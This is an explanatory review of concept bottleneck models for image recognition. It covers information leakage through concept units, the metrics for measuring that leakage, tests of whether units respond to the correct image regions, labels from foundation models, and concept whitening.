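Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues explain in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) why meaningless units can do so well. A network's activations often vary in far fewer independent ways than there are activations. For example, if one activation, h₂, is always twice another, h₁, then the single score 3h₁ + h₂ equals 5h₁. Dividing the score by 5 gives h₁, and doubling that gives h₂. More generally, if d activations vary in only m independent linear ways, then m random weighted sums are almost always enough to reconstruct every activation exactly. A label predictor can learn to reconstruct the activations from these sums and apply the original network's classifier. On photographs in 100 categories, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that concept layers built from meaningful concepts performed about as well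 as random layers of the same size.

These results show that high task accuracy is weak evidence that a concept layer represents its concepts. They don't measure leakage in supervised models, because the units were not trained on human concept labels.

Extra information can also enter through the labels. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) examines a method that labels concepts with an object detector, but looks for each concept only in images of the classes it belongs to. When the researchers replaced the concept names with random phrases such as "bird pizza", the model still sometimes identified the bird correctly from one or two concepts, because the labeling method had tied each phrase to particular species.

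### A task with a missing concept

The effect of joint training is strongest when the labelled concepts leave out information needed for the task. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers, p, q and r, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The three concepts were whether each number was positive, and the task was to predict whether at least two were positive. The network's seven inputs were values calculated from the numbers, such as p + sin p.

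In the main test, the researchers labelled only the concepts for p and q and gave the model only two units. The signs of p and q determine the answer when they agree, which happens half the time. When they disagree, the answer depends on r, and a predictor that knows only p and q has to guess. The best possible accuracy from the true labels is therefore 75 percent, and the best possible AUC is 0.875. A network trained on the true labels reached both limits. The bottleneck model, which should have had no more information, reached an AUC of 0.999.

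The two labelled units also carried information about the missing concept. Each unit predicted its own concept with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98, and the sign of r with an AUC of about 0.75. The coin-flip unit has the same AUC of about 0.75 for y. A unit gets this AUC if it ranks inputs first by its own concept, and then by the other fact within each group.

The leakage continued when the researchers labelled all three concepts. Each unit then predicted the other two concepts with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67, although the concepts were independent and a pure unit would score 0.5. The researchers also added a third, unlabelled unit to the two-concept model, hoping it would represent r. Its AUC for r averaged 0.4 and varied widely between runs, while the labelled units still predicted r with AUCs of almost 0.7. Giving the concept loss more weight did not fully solve the problem either, because a large weight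 significantly reduced task accuracy.

### When extra information helps

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such leakage is often necessary because most real concept sets are incomplete, and a model that uses only the labelled concepts will then do badly. With 22 labelled concepts, a bottleneck model trained to avoid leakage identified 47.6 percent of birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled units identified 73.3 percent and predicted the concepts almost as well (average AUC of 0.937 against 0.939). The second model was also trained with a penalty for wrong answers after an expert had corrected every concept, and its accuracy rose as experts supplied more concepts.

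On this view, leakage is benign if the extra information supplies what the concepts lack and is separate from the part of the representation that an expert overwrites. The coin-flip unit fails the second condition because a single number holds both c and y.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that these conditions do not make corrections safe. They constructed cases in which the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as closely as desired, yet correcting a concept increases the average task error by an arbitrarily large amount. The label predictor uses the concept and the extra information together, so if an expert corrects the concept but leaves the extra information unchanged, the prediction can be worse than before the correction. In their experiments, incomplete concept sets were associated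 with more of this harm.

Besides making up for an incomplete concept set, soft units can express uncertainty. A value near 0.5 can indicate that the concept is hard to judge, which is sometimes relevant to the task. Lockhart and colleagues built a data set in which the concept was impossible to determine for every input with task label 0. Task accuracy was 99.7 percent with soft outputs and 51.9 percent with rounded ones. A person could understand this extra information, although the unit's name does not indicate it. In the digit test, by contrast, the soft values carried information unrelated to doubt about whether a digit was a 4.

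### What a useful concept unit is evidence of

A unit may help a model predict labels because it carries information beyond the concept it is named for, just as the "is 4" unit was useful for images that contained no 4s. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that if a model diagnoses Parkinson's disease accurately from a unit named "increased tremors", a doctor could wrongly conclude that tremors and the disease go together in the data. The weight that a label predictor gives to a unit can also mislead. In the test with three numbers, the trained model made the concept for p look more important than it was.

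A unit's usefulness also depends on technical choices unrelated to the concept. In the test with three groups of points, the label predictor reached 95.9 percent accuracy from raw scores, but only 89.5 percent when the researchers converted the scores to values between 0 and 1. The concepts and their relation to the task were the same in both cases.

Schmalwasser and colleagues showed that a trained label predictor can hide this problem completely. They used drawings of objects with known shapes, colours and textures, and took concept labels from an object detector. The resulting units predicted about 85 percent of the concepts correctly, and the trained label predictor classified every drawing correctly. When the researchers replaced the predictor with the correct rule for working out the class from the concepts, accuracy fell to 4 percent, close to the 3 percent or so expected from guessing.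 The trained predictor had been using the units in a way that did not depend on the concepts they were named after.

When true concept labels are available, a label predictor trained on them provides a better test of whether the concepts matter to the task. In the three-number experiment, such a predictor reached an AUC of 0.875 using the two labelled concepts, so the rest of the model's performance came from something else. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if soft units predict the answer better than hard ones, the list of concepts may be irrelevant to the task or too coarse, and an expert may be able to find better concepts by examining what the soft values have in common.

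## Measuring the extra information

A rough way to measure leakage is to round the concept units to 0 or 1 and see how much information disappears. Saralajew and colleagues trained joint bottleneck models on the per-photograph bird labels, then fitted one probe to predict the species from the soft units and another to predict it from the rounded ones. The first probe was right for 57.2 percent of photographs and the second for 52.1 percent, so rounding lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

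This comparison misses information that remains after rounding. When Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers the true labels for each photograph, the best one identified only 37.5 percent of the birds, far fewer than the probe on the rounded units. Part of the difference may be legitimate, since a single crowdworker labelled each photograph and a network may judge a wing better than a careless worker. But a network that recognises the species can also predict its typical attributes, and those yes-or-no answers then identify the species better than the visible attributes do. A measure of leakage therefore needs to compare the units with the true concepts.

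### Two scores based on the true concepts

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, built this comparison into two scores. Their concepts-task score measures how much more a unit reveals about the task label than its true concept does:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ is the unit's output, c is the true concept, y is the task label and H(y) is the uncertainty about y. Dividing by H(y) puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1, and a model's score is the average over its concepts. In the coin-flip example, the unit carries one bit of information about the label, the true concept carries none, and the uncertainty about the label is one bit, so the score is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value.

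The interconcept score applies the same idea to pairs of units:

ICL = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ)·H(ĉⱼ)))

The subtraction accounts for concepts that tend to occur together. Birds with black wings often have black tails, so two clean units for these concepts should share some information. Suppose instead that two concepts are independent coin flips, and each unit has four possible outputs that reveal both flips. The units share two bits, each has two bits of uncertainty, and the score is 2/√(2×2) = 1. If one unit reveals both flips and the other reveals only its own, they share one bit and the score is 1/√(2×1), or about 0.71.

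### Equal accuracy, unequal leakage

Two models can predict the concepts equally well and still differ in how much other information their units carry. In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) trained two identical bottleneck models on computer-drawn shapes, but gave 75 percent of one model's training images a background colour that matched the task label. On test images without the coloured backgrounds, both models predicted the concepts about equally well, but the one trained on coloured backgrounds struggled to predict the task label, even though the true concepts completely determined it. Its units had probably encoded the background along with the concepts, and its label predictor had come to rely on the background.

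Task accuracy can also far exceed what the concepts support, as in *CBM-Bench*, by Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026). They tested six designs on PartImageNet, which has photographs in 158 categories but labels for only 40 concepts. All six designs predicted the concepts with 98 or 99 percent accuracy.

| Source of the prediction | Task accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concept labels | about 12% |
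| Three designs with hard units | 9–10% |
| Three designs with soft units | 71–75% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 77% |

The soft designs were about six times as accurate as the true concepts allow. This shows, without an estimate of mutual information, that most of their accuracy came from something other than the 40 concepts.

### How far to trust the scores

Parisini and colleagues say their scores strongly predict how models behave under intervention, and do so better than earlier measures. But even a score that had a correlation of 0.7 with the harm done by interventions would account for only about half of the variation in harm between models, assuming a linear relationship. Such a score could help compare groups of models, but would be less reliable for judging whether a doctor can safely correct a particular one.

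A low average score can also hide a lot of leakage. Alshami and colleagues found that the concepts-task score was almost zero for hard designs and higher for soft ones, and they suggest that near-perfect concept accuracy limited the leakage in the soft designs. The PartImageNet results make that explanation hard to accept. If the 158 categories are equally common, the task label has about 7.3 bits of uncertainty. If each of the 40 units carried just 0.1 bit of extra information, the average score would be about 0.014, but the whole layer could carry up to 4 extra bits, more than half of what is needed to name the category. Hard units also score lower partly because each carries at most one bit, which limits its score on this task to about 0.14.

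*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports another way to get a low leakage score, which is to predict the task label from the image instead of from the concepts. A design called ECBM does this and scored 0.002 for concepts-task leakage, compared with 0.052 for the standard bottleneck model and 0.108 for a probabilistic design. ECBM's units may well be clean, but they are a poor guide to how the model reaches its answer.

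Noisy labels can push the score the other way. Suppose the task label is 1 exactly when a bird's wing is black, half the birds have black wings, and a worker mislabels one wing in ten. The worker's concept label carries about 0.53 bits about the task label. A unit that always detects the real wing colour carries a full bit, so its leakage score is 0.47 even though it encodes only wing colour. A high score therefore shows that the unit differs from its label, which is a problem only if the label is right.

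Labels shared by a whole species create the opposite problem. A unit that responds to the species instead of the wing can match its concept label exactly and so score zero. The score measures what a unit contains beyond its label, not which part of the photograph the unit responds to.

### Overwriting the units as a test

Interventions can test for extra information without estimating its amount. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* compares a model's accuracy using its own concept predictions with its accuracy when true values replace all of them. If the label predictor uses what the concepts mean, accuracy should stay the same or rise. If accuracy falls, the predictor was probably relying on information that the true values do not contain.

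A fall is strong evidence of leakage but not quite proof. It could also happen because the substituted values lie outside the range that the label predictor learned to use, as in some of Koh and colleagues' bird models, or because the concept labels are wrong for an unusual bird.

A rise is much weaker evidence that the units are clean. An independently trained label predictor, for example, responds well to corrections even if the units carry plenty of extra information.

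Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of leakage also describes an ordinary network trained with no concept loss. During training, Espinosa Zarlenga overwrote 22 of the units in the second-to-last layer with true concept values and penalised the network for wrong answers afterwards. The training never directly rewarded these units for predicting concepts, and the rest of the layer could still pass on any other information. Yet the trained network responded well to corrections, and the 22 units predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

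Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that leakage does not necessarily make interventions ineffective, and the experiment supports this. The experiment also means that a model's good response to interventions cannot show that it has no leakage, because a suitable training penalty can produce that response in a network with no bottleneck.

The label predictor's weights are not a reliable check either. Espinosa Zarlenga compared a bottleneck trained to avoid leakage with the model that had 500 additional unlabelled units, listing the five units with the largest weights for each bird species in each model. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, close to the 4.45 shared by two training runs of the first model. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as a sign that the two models use the concepts in much the same way.

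That may be true of the concepts, but the five largest weights leave out hundreds of smaller ones that can matter together. A better clue is accuracy higher than the concepts can support. After several corrections, the model with unlabelled units was more accurate than the clean bottleneck with every concept corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga also considers this a likely sign of leakage.

### Predicting other concepts from a unit

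Before Parisini and colleagues proposed their scores, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues had introduced the oracle impurity score. For every unit i and concept j, they train a small classifier to predict concept j from unit i, and enter its AUC in a table. They build a second table in the same way from the true concept labels. The score measures the distance between the tables:

OIS = (2/k)·‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖

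where k is the number of concepts, π(ĉ, c) is the table for the units and π(c, c) is the table for the true labels. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If black wings predict black tails in the true labels, a "black wing" unit may predict them equally well without raising the score.

The researchers tested the score on artificial units for five correlated concepts. In the pure version, a unit had a random value between 0.95 and 1 when its concept was present, and between 0 and 0.05 when it was absent. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 narrow bands, one for each combination of the other four concepts. Each unit's value therefore encoded all five concepts but stayed close to 0 or 1.

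The oracle impurity score rose from 0.047 for the pure units to 0.226 for the impure ones. Of four existing measures from research on separating the factors behind data, three showed no significant difference between the versions, and the fourth changed by less than half a percentage point. The new score was clearly better than these measures, but it still missed most of the impurity. Its formula gives about 0.75 for a classifier that recovers everything in the impure units, assuming the hidden variables behind the concepts have a correlation of 0.25. The small classifiers apparently could not separate bands only about 0.003 wide.

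Another weakness of the oracle impurity score is that it combines missing information with extra information, and it counts extra information only if that information helps to predict another labelled concept. The coin-flip unit predicts its own concept perfectly and there are no other concepts to predict, so its score is 0, even though it reveals the entire task label. A unit that outputs random noise leaks nothing, but its score is 1 because its AUC for its own concept is 0.5.

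Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added a niche impurity score for information spread across several units. It sets aside the units whose correlation with a concept exceeds a cut-off, measures how well the remaining units predict that concept, and repeats this for many cut-offs. A score of 0.5 should mean that the remaining units contain no information about the concept. But the score does not subtract the information that the true concepts contain about each other, and in the test with correlated concepts, even the pure units scored 0.66, while the impure ones scored 0.72.

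Researchers still use both measures, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026). But the measures can miss a unit that predicts its concept correctly from irrelevant parts of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that both measures indicated no impurity even in models whose concept predictions depended heavily on such parts.

Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) examined a model's decisions rather than its units in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their measure, irrelevant concept contribution, is meant to detect decisions that rely on information irrelevant to the answer. They report that models can match the best image classifiers while using only relevant concepts that count in favour of the answer.

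This would catch a model that identifies a crow from its "webbed feet" unit. But someone has to decide which concepts are relevant, and even a relevant unit can leak extra information. For example, the exact value of a "black wing" unit could separate crows from ravens.

### Estimating information from a limited sample

Apart from interventions, most of these measures depend on how well an estimator can find the extra information. The usual way to estimate mutual information for a single unit is to divide its range into bins and count how often each bin occurs with each label. If the bins are 0.05 wide, all 16 bands that encode the other concepts in the impure units fall into the same bin, and the estimate shows no leakage. Much narrower bins would separate the bands, but each bin would hold few examples, so chance patterns would start to look like information.

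Measuring leakage by sorting values into bins becomes impractical when a design represents each concept with a vector of numbers. Ten bins for each of 16 numbers would make 10¹⁶ cells, more than any data set could fill. As Espinosa Zarlenga notes, researchers can only estimate leakage in such vectors or judge it from indirect signs.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid bins by training two classifiers. One predicts the task label from the true concepts, and the other predicts it from the true concepts and the units together. The improvement in the second classifier's predictions estimates

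I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

which is the information that the units add for someone who already knows every true concept. For the coin-flip unit, this is one bit.

Measuring all the units together also detects leakage that Parisini and colleagues' scores would miss. Suppose the task label says whether two hidden coins show different sides, and one unit leaks the result of the first coin while another leaks the result of the second. Neither result alone helps predict the label, and the coins are independent, so both scores are zero. A predictor that receives both units always predicts the label correctly, so the conditional measure is one bit.

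Makonnen and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data in which they controlled how many input features leaked into the units. The estimates generally fell as leakage fell, most smoothly with XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees. Random forests often gave negative estimates, although true mutual information cannot be negative.

Negative values can arise because each classifier's prediction error overstates the uncertainty it is meant to measure. If the classifier with more inputs overfits the training data, it can predict new data worse than the simpler classifier does. Makonnen and colleagues treat negative values as a technical warning and trust the overall trend. This is reasonable for comparing versions of a model, but it makes a small positive estimate weak evidence of leakage and a near-zero estimate weak evidence of its absence. They also used no real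 data in their experiments, and mainly checked that the estimates moved in the right direction, not that they matched a known amount of information.

### What causes leakage

At least four things encourage leakage: an incomplete concept set, units that can express too much, a label predictor that does not suit the task, and weak concept supervision.

The 40 concepts in the PartImageNet results were incomplete, and the soft units made up for what they left out. Units with more freedom can do this more easily. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found higher oracle impurity scores in bottlenecks that passed on raw scores, which can take any value, than in bottlenecks that passed on probabilities. In one comparison, both kinds of model had fairly similar accuracy, but correcting randomly chosen concepts raised task accuracy in the probability model and sharply lowered it in the raw-score model.

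An unsuitable label predictor can cause leakage even when the concept set is complete. Suppose the task label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear label predictor, which can only add up weighted inputs and apply a cut-off, gets at most 75 percent right from the true concepts. Joint training can solve the problem by adjusting the units:

| True concepts | Task label | Unit outputs | Sum of outputs |
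|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.9, 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.4, 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 |

Every output is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is perfect. A label predictor that answers 1 when the sum is above 1.25 is also always right. But if an expert replaces the outputs with the true concepts, the sums become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and only the first answer is still right. Label accuracy falls from 100 to 25 percent because the units had been computing part of the mapping from concepts to label.

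Trained models behave similarly. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave two models the same concept predictor but label predictors of different sizes. The model with the smaller label predictor had higher impurity scores, and its accuracy fell after interventions. Shrinking the concept predictor raised impurity even more and lowered concept accuracy. Developers often prefer a simple label predictor because it is easier for people to inspect, but one that is too simple for the task can make the units harder to interpret.

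When concept supervision is weak, the task loss can change what the concept units encode. Saralajew and colleagues measured this in a network that could use only small patches of each bird photograph. When they trained it on class-level concept labels alone, a probe on its concept units identified 43 percent of the species. When they added the task loss, the figure rose to 55 percent, while concept accuracy fell from 90 to 71 percent.

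In a preliminary experiment with joint bottlenecks on synthetic data, Makonnen and colleagues found that estimated leakage fell steadily as they raised λ, the weight on the concept loss. But stronger supervision does not always remove leakage. Sequential training corresponds to an infinitely large λ, and the "is 4" and "is 5" units in Mahinpei and colleagues' digit test still leaked when trained that way.

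A large λ also reduced task accuracy in Mahinpei and colleagues' test with three numbers. Developers therefore cannot simply raise λ until the leakage disappears. They also have to choose concepts that cover the task and a label predictor that can compute the answer from them.

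## Whether concept units respond to the right evidence

A concept unit can be free of leakage and still respond to the wrong part of the image. If every grey-legged species in the collection has a distinctive head, a "grey leg" unit can respond to the head instead. The unit is then wrong only on birds that have one feature without the other, as an unusual bird might.

### What saliency maps show

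A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how much it influences a chosen output. The simplest kind measures how much the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter or darker.

Different kinds of map can give different results for the same unit. Suppose a unit outputs h + w, up to a maximum of 1, where h and w measure how black the head and wing are. For a bird with h = w = 1, a slight change to either leaves the output at 1, so the simple map is blank even though the unit depends on both. Integrated gradients, another method, adds up the effects of small changes as a blank image gradually turns into the real one, and gives the head and wing half the credit each.

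In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) applied three such methods to bird models whose concept predictions were correct. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and no method highlighted the leg for "leg colour". This happened with both joint and independent training. Independent training does not use the task loss to train the concept units, so the task loss cannot be the only cause.

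The researchers judged bottleneck models against three goals:

- Interpretability: people can see which concepts matter to the answer.
- Predictability: the concepts alone are enough to predict the answer.
- Intervenability: replacing predicted concepts with true ones improves the answer.

To test predictability, they trained knee x-ray models with one concept at a time. Predicting the arthritis grade from the true value of the tenth concept gave an error of 0.80. A joint model with only that concept unit had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 for a joint model with all ten. The sequential and independent models had errors of 0.75 and 0.79, close to the 0.80 from the true value.

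Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only way to meet all three goals. But their maps for the independent model were no better than those for the joint model. None of the goals requires a unit to respond to the body part in its name, so a model could meet all of them and still predict leg colour from the head.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, measured how far the maps' most relevant pixels were from the bird parts named by the concepts. Their independent model predicted almost 97 percent of the concepts correctly, but the most relevant pixel was on average about 100 pixels from the part's marked position, in images 299 pixels wide. Units with similar outputs also tended to have similar maps, which suggests that they responded to the same features.

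### Changing the parts of an image that should not matter

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues altered the images instead of drawing maps. They define a concept's local region as the smallest part of an input that fully determines the concept. A model respects locality if changes outside that region don't change the concept prediction.

Their harshest test searched for the most damaging change. For each concept j, they looked for an altered image x′ that maximised

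|g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|

while keeping x′ identical to the original x inside the concept's local region. The images contained squares and triangles at fixed positions, and the shape at one position gave no clue to the others. Every network predicted every concept perfectly. Even so, the search moved the average concept prediction by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Weight penalties and training on altered images did not bring the figure below about 0.6 without reducing accuracy. Neither did adding a direct path from the image to the answer, which other researchers had proposed as a remedy for leakage.

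This result shows that irrelevant pixels can change a concept unit's output, but not that they normally do. The search may produce images unlike any the network would receive in use, and ordinary image classifiers are vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

A gentler test compared pairs of real images that shared the concept in question but differed in others. The variety of the training data mattered most in this test. Networks trained on half of the available concept combinations changed their predictions by 0.06 on images with eight shapes, and by 0.14 on images of birds and everyday scenes. Predictions changed more in networks trained on fewer combinations.

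The researchers also blacked out parts of the image. The first number in each cell of the table is the average change in a concept prediction when the mask covered that concept's own region, and the second is the change when it covered an unrelated concept's region. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a vector, probabilistic models add a measure of uncertainty to that vector, and label-free models use a vision-language model instead of human labels.

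| Design | Shapes | Birds | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.500 / 0.052 | 0.113 / 0.107 | 0.144 / 0.095 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.380 / 0.355 | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.024 / 0.020 |
| Probabilistic model | 0.384 / 0.329 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.024 / 0.008 |
| Label-free model | not tested | 0.053 / 0.052 | not tested |

On the shapes, the standard bottleneck responded about ten times as strongly to the right region as to a wrong one, although the adversarial search could move its predictions by the full 1.0. On birds, the choice of which part to mask made almost no difference. The models could still predict the colour of a masked tail, presumably from the body or the head.

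Covering the wrong shape affected the embedding and probabilistic designs almost as much as covering the right one, and on birds their units barely responded to either mask. These results make it hard to accept the researchers' view that the two designs are promising, which they based on the adversarial search moving them less on the shapes (0.72 and 0.64).

### Evidence that does not depend on a map

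Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspected that existing saliency methods might be unsuited to bottleneck models. Alshami and colleagues later measured the share of positive relevance that fell inside the marked body part. For the same standard bird models, this share was 22, 28 or 65 percent, depending on the saliency method. One design ranked last of six under one method and tied for first under another. A saliency map that misses the leg is therefore weak evidence on its own.

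*SUB* (2025) tests this more directly, using synthetic images that swap one attribute of a known bird species for another. People recognised the new attribute 94 percent of the time, while the best bottleneck model detected it 45.7 percent of the time. *SUB* describes this as worse than chance, but that comparison is a little unfair. Most attributes are absent from most birds, so a unit may be biased towards predicting absence.

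Alshami and colleagues' results on the same images rule out that explanation. Their standard bottleneck marked the new attribute as present in 28 percent of cases and the removed one in 39 percent. A general bias against marking attributes as present would lower both rates. All six designs marked the removed attribute as present more often than the new one, as expected if the units responded to the species.

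Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of each photograph that a concept described. In a concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's output by only 0.034 on average, and blurring a random area produced about half that drop. Blurring the described part still changed the predicted species in 19 percent of cases, so the model was using that part for its answer even though the units named after it barely responded.

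### Labels that always occur together

These failures may say more about the labels than about bottlenecks. Let w be 1 when a bird's wing is black and h be 1 when its head is black, and suppose that the "black wing" unit outputs

a·w + (1 − a)·h

where training chooses a. If wings and heads always match in the training photographs, the output equals the label for every value of a, and the concept loss cannot distinguish a wing detector from a head detector. If they differ in 1 percent of photographs, the average squared error is 0.01·(1 − a)², so a unit that ignores the wing completely has an error of only 0.01.

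Training may even favour a unit that responds to the wrong part of the bird. If the bird's pose hides the wing in 5 percent of photographs and never hides the head, a unit that responds only to the wing will be right only about half the time in those cases. It therefore gets about 2.5 percent of all photographs wrong, while a unit that responds only to the head gets 1 percent wrong.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* gives a more general bound. Suppose the other concepts provide s clues, each present in at least a share β of images, and each wrong about the target concept at most a share α of the time. Then some predictor can use those clues alone and have an error of at most

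α + (1 − β)ˢ

With six clues, each present in half the images and wrong 2 percent of the time, the error is at most 0.02 + 0.5⁶, or about 3.6 percent. A "black tail" unit could therefore be right on 96 percent of photographs without using any pixels of the tail. The proof assumes the clues are independent, so the error could be higher if they overlap.

Changing the labels changes which evidence a network uses. Saralajew and colleagues built a network in which each concept output came from one small patch of the photograph, so they could trace each output to its exact source without a saliency map. With species-level labels, the patch was near the right place for 80 percent of head concepts but only 18 percent of body concepts. The network mostly used the head as a substitute for the body, wings and tail. When each photograph had its own labels, the figures were 59 percent for the head and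 46 percent for the body. The network relied less on the shortcut, but the patch was still in the right place for only 8 percent of tail concepts and 4 percent of leg concepts.

The per-photograph bird labels contain many mistakes, so they do not show what accurate labels could achieve. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested accurate labels using pictures of playing cards. Each picture showed three cards, the concepts were the individual cards, and the task was to name the poker hand. Every card labelled as present was visible.

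When the hands varied from picture to picture, most units had 70 to 80 percent of their positive relevance on the correct card. In a network trained without concept labels, the share was 30 to 40 percent, about what an even spread over three cards would give.

The researchers then gave each type of hand one fixed set of three cards. The labels were still correct for every picture, and the models still predicted almost every concept correctly, but most units no longer relied on the right card. The two of hearts and the four of hearts, for example, now appeared only together, in the straight flush, so the network could not learn from the training data which was which. The four of clubs appeared in two hands, with different cards in each, and its unit responded mainly to the right card.

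Accurate labels for each image were therefore not enough, and the cards also had to appear in varied combinations. The evidence comes from saliency maps, but the same method gave very different results for the two sets of pictures, so the method itself is unlikely to explain the difference.

Furby and colleagues found a less clear pattern in chest x-rays. With labels for each image, different concepts had distinct maps, but when the researchers kept only images with a few fixed combinations of findings, all the concepts had nearly the same map. Even for the best concept, though, on average less than 40 percent of the relevance fell inside the regions that radiologists had marked, and for some findings, such as lung opacity, the share was higher with the fixed combinations. A program had extracted the training labels from written reports, and the researchers counted uncertain findings as present.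 Because the labels were varied but unreliable, the results don't show whether accurate ones would have worked as well for x-rays as they did for cards.

### Concept labels from foundation models

Labeling every image accurately is expensive, so many developers now get labels from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of data. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) presents examples from earlier designs that used such labels. In these examples, most maps of the image regions linked to a concept highlighted irrelevant regions or several parts at once.

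Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared such labels with existing human annotations, which they treated as expert labels. They used computer-drawn shapes, photographs of celebrities' faces and the bird collection, and gave every model the same list of concepts. The labels came from three systems: CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a phrase; Grounding DINO, which detects objects described in words; and LLaVA, which answers questions about images.

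The quality of the labels varied widely. On birds, Grounding DINO had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90, so its labels were nearly always right and it missed few of the expert ones. On faces, LLaVA had the best results, at 0.69 and 0.67. On the shapes, CLIP had only 0.32 and 0.30, although the concepts were as simple as "red floor".

The next table gives two scores for models trained on each set of labels. The first number in each cell is for the concept predictions and the second is for the final answers. Higher is better for both.

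| Source of concept labels | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.95 | 0.91 / 0.69 |
| CLIP | 0.31 / 0.96 | 0.41 / 0.99 | 0.25 / 0.68 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.24 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.98 | 0.79 / 0.60 |
| LLaVA | 0.17 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.95 | 0.43 / 0.66 |

In Debole and colleagues' tests, models trained on foundation-model labels predicted the concepts much less well than models trained on expert labels, but often gave equally good final answers. The exception was Grounding DINO on birds, where the labels were good. The paper calls its concept score AUC, but the numbers look more like areas under a precision-recall curve, though the comparison holds either way. An AUC of 0.17 would mean that the units usually ranked images without the concept above images with it. On a precision-recall curve, guessing scores about as much as the share of images that have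 the concept, which is 0.12 for the shapes, since each image has 5 of the 42 concepts.

The models also differed in design, so the labels do not explain every gap. The fairest comparison is between the models trained on expert labels and on LLaVA labels, because both used the same type of image network. The choice of labels had an inconsistent effect on leakage. On the researchers' own leakage scale from 0 to 1, the LLaVA-trained model scored 0.99 on faces, against 0.41 with expert labels, but 0.02 on birds, against 0.10.

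The units also encoded other concepts that often appear alongside their own. In the face model trained on LLaVA's labels, the "wearing lipstick" unit carried information about arched eyebrows, rosy cheeks and necklaces. Stronger labelling models would probably make fewer mistakes than the ones in this study, which were small even for the time, but even a perfect labeller would mark lipstick and necklaces on many of the same faces. Grounding DINO's labels for birds scored well because they agreed with species-level labels, in which concepts also occur together.

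### When a label settles what a unit means

One remedy is to train on marked image regions as well as concept labels, as the model in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) does. For regions that cover less than 1 percent of the image, its evidence fell in the right place 83.8 percent of the time, compared with 39 to 52 percent for three other designs. The same architecture did much worse without the region training. Marked regions can help a model distinguish a wing from a head, but not a wing's colour from its pattern if the two always occur together.

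Supervision determines what a unit represents only when the training data separate the concept from features that usually occur with it. For "black wing", the data must include enough black-winged birds with pale heads, and pale-winged birds with black heads, that ignoring the wing noticeably raises the loss. Labels for true and false statements are similarly ambiguous whenever truth coincides with something else in the training data.

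## Concept whitening: giving each concept its own axis

Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), rearranges one layer of a network so that each labelled concept has its own axis, at right angles to the axes of the other concepts. It leaves the remaining axes free. This is less strict than a concept bottleneck, which makes the network compute its answer from the labelled concepts alone. In one of the paper's networks, seven of the layer's 512 axes stood for concepts.

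Chen and colleagues wanted to correct a problem with concept directions in ordinary networks. If all the activations lie far from zero, or form a long, narrow cloud, the directions from zero to two unrelated concepts can be almost the same. Moving the activations towards "bed" then also moves them towards "airplane".

### Centring, whitening and rotating a layer

The method needs examples of each concept as well as the usual training data for the task, but the two can come from different datasets. Chen and colleagues trained networks to recognise scenes, such as bedrooms and airfields. They cropped their concept examples, such as beds and airplanes, from a separate collection of photographs, so they did not have to label the objects in the scenes.

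The layer first centres its activations z by subtracting their average, μ. It then whitens them, which means multiplying them by a matrix W so that every activation has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. W comes from the covariance matrix Σ, which lists the variance of each activation and how each pair varies together:

Σ = DΛDᵀ, W = DΛ^(−1/2)Dᵀ

The columns of D are the directions in which the cloud of activations is stretched, and Λ holds the variance along each one. Whitening divides the activations' coordinate along each direction by the square root of its variance, which makes the cloud round.

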